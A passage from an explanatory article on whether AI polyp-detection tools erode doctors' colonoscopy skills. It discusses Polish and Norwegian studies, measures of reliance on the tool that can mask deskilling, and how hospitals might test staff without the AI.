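The comparison was not randomized. The first period fell mostly in autumn and the second in winter, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences between the patients could explain part of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely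 to turn into cancer, was almost the same in both periods.

If the decline is real, it may be because doctors started to wait for the AI's marks. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find a growth within three months, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was on. In another letter under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the AI fails.

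Three of the study's researchers replied to the letters, calling their work hypothesis-generating and asking for proper trials. In 20 earlier randomized trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. The researchers pointed out that if doctors who use AI on some patients become less careful with the others, part of that gain comes from worse performance in the comparison group.

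### A trial that found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

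| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after they stopped using AI differed significantly from their results before they started. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

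Both studies may be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegians had lost it altogether and had to rely on themselves again. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI has gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its tool, but doctors at a hospital that keeps it could still perform worse when the software fails.

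Evidence on trainees is also fairly encouraging, though thin. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

### Why a hospital may not notice

As clinicians' skills fade, a tool's errors become harder to catch because clinicians rely on their own judgement to spot them. In the clinic with 100 cases, the tool was wrong in 15, and the clinician's first answer was right in 10 of those. Suppose that after a year of using the tool, the clinician would get only 6 of those 15 right. The most cases the two could get right together would then fall from 95 to 91.

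Neither of the two reliance rates would show this loss of skill. A clinician who keeps all 6 correct answers scores 100% for holding firm, the same as one who keeps all 10, because the rate excludes the 4 cases where the clinician and the tool are now both wrong. The clinician would also agree with the tool more often, which a manager could mistake for growing trust.

A hospital therefore also needs to measure how well its staff do without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off. But if AI really raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, switching it off for one patient in ten would mean that doctors find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Doctors could do some of the practice on recorded colonoscopies instead, without switching the tool off for patients.

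AI scribes could also weaken checking, because clinicians who let a scribe write their notes may recall less about the patient. AHRQ notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. Clinicians who recall less would have less to compare the draft with, especially if they read it at the end of the day.

### How long a transition period should last

How much people learn during a transition depends on how many cases they handle rather than how many weeks pass, although a fixed end date is easy to plan and lets managers schedule when trainers leave the ward. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, about 21 per doctor, so that doctors could get used to the AI. That may be enough to learn what the marks on the screen mean, but it is probably too few to learn which growths the AI misses.

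An employer could instead end the period for each person when they pass a test with cases where the tool gives correct advice, gives wrong advice or misses a problem. This fits the purpose of the transition period better, but a short test is unreliable. If the pass mark is to catch 8 of 10 errors, a doctor who catches 80% of such errors on average will fail about a third of the time. Results for a whole department would be more reliable. A pass also applies only to the version of the tool used in the test.

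Repeated checks address these threats best. The hospital could end daily support on a fixed date, then test staff regularly and whenever an update adds errors in cases where they have learned to trust the tool. Ten test cases every three months, at three minutes each, would take each doctor two hours a year. That seems reasonable for a tool that looks for cancer, but excessive for one that drafts appointment letters.

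The right interval between checks is still a guess. The students in Becker and colleagues' experiments took their tests during the search task, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. A large hospital could find out by testing a random half of its staff every three months and the other half once a year, then comparing how many errors each group catches at the end of the year.
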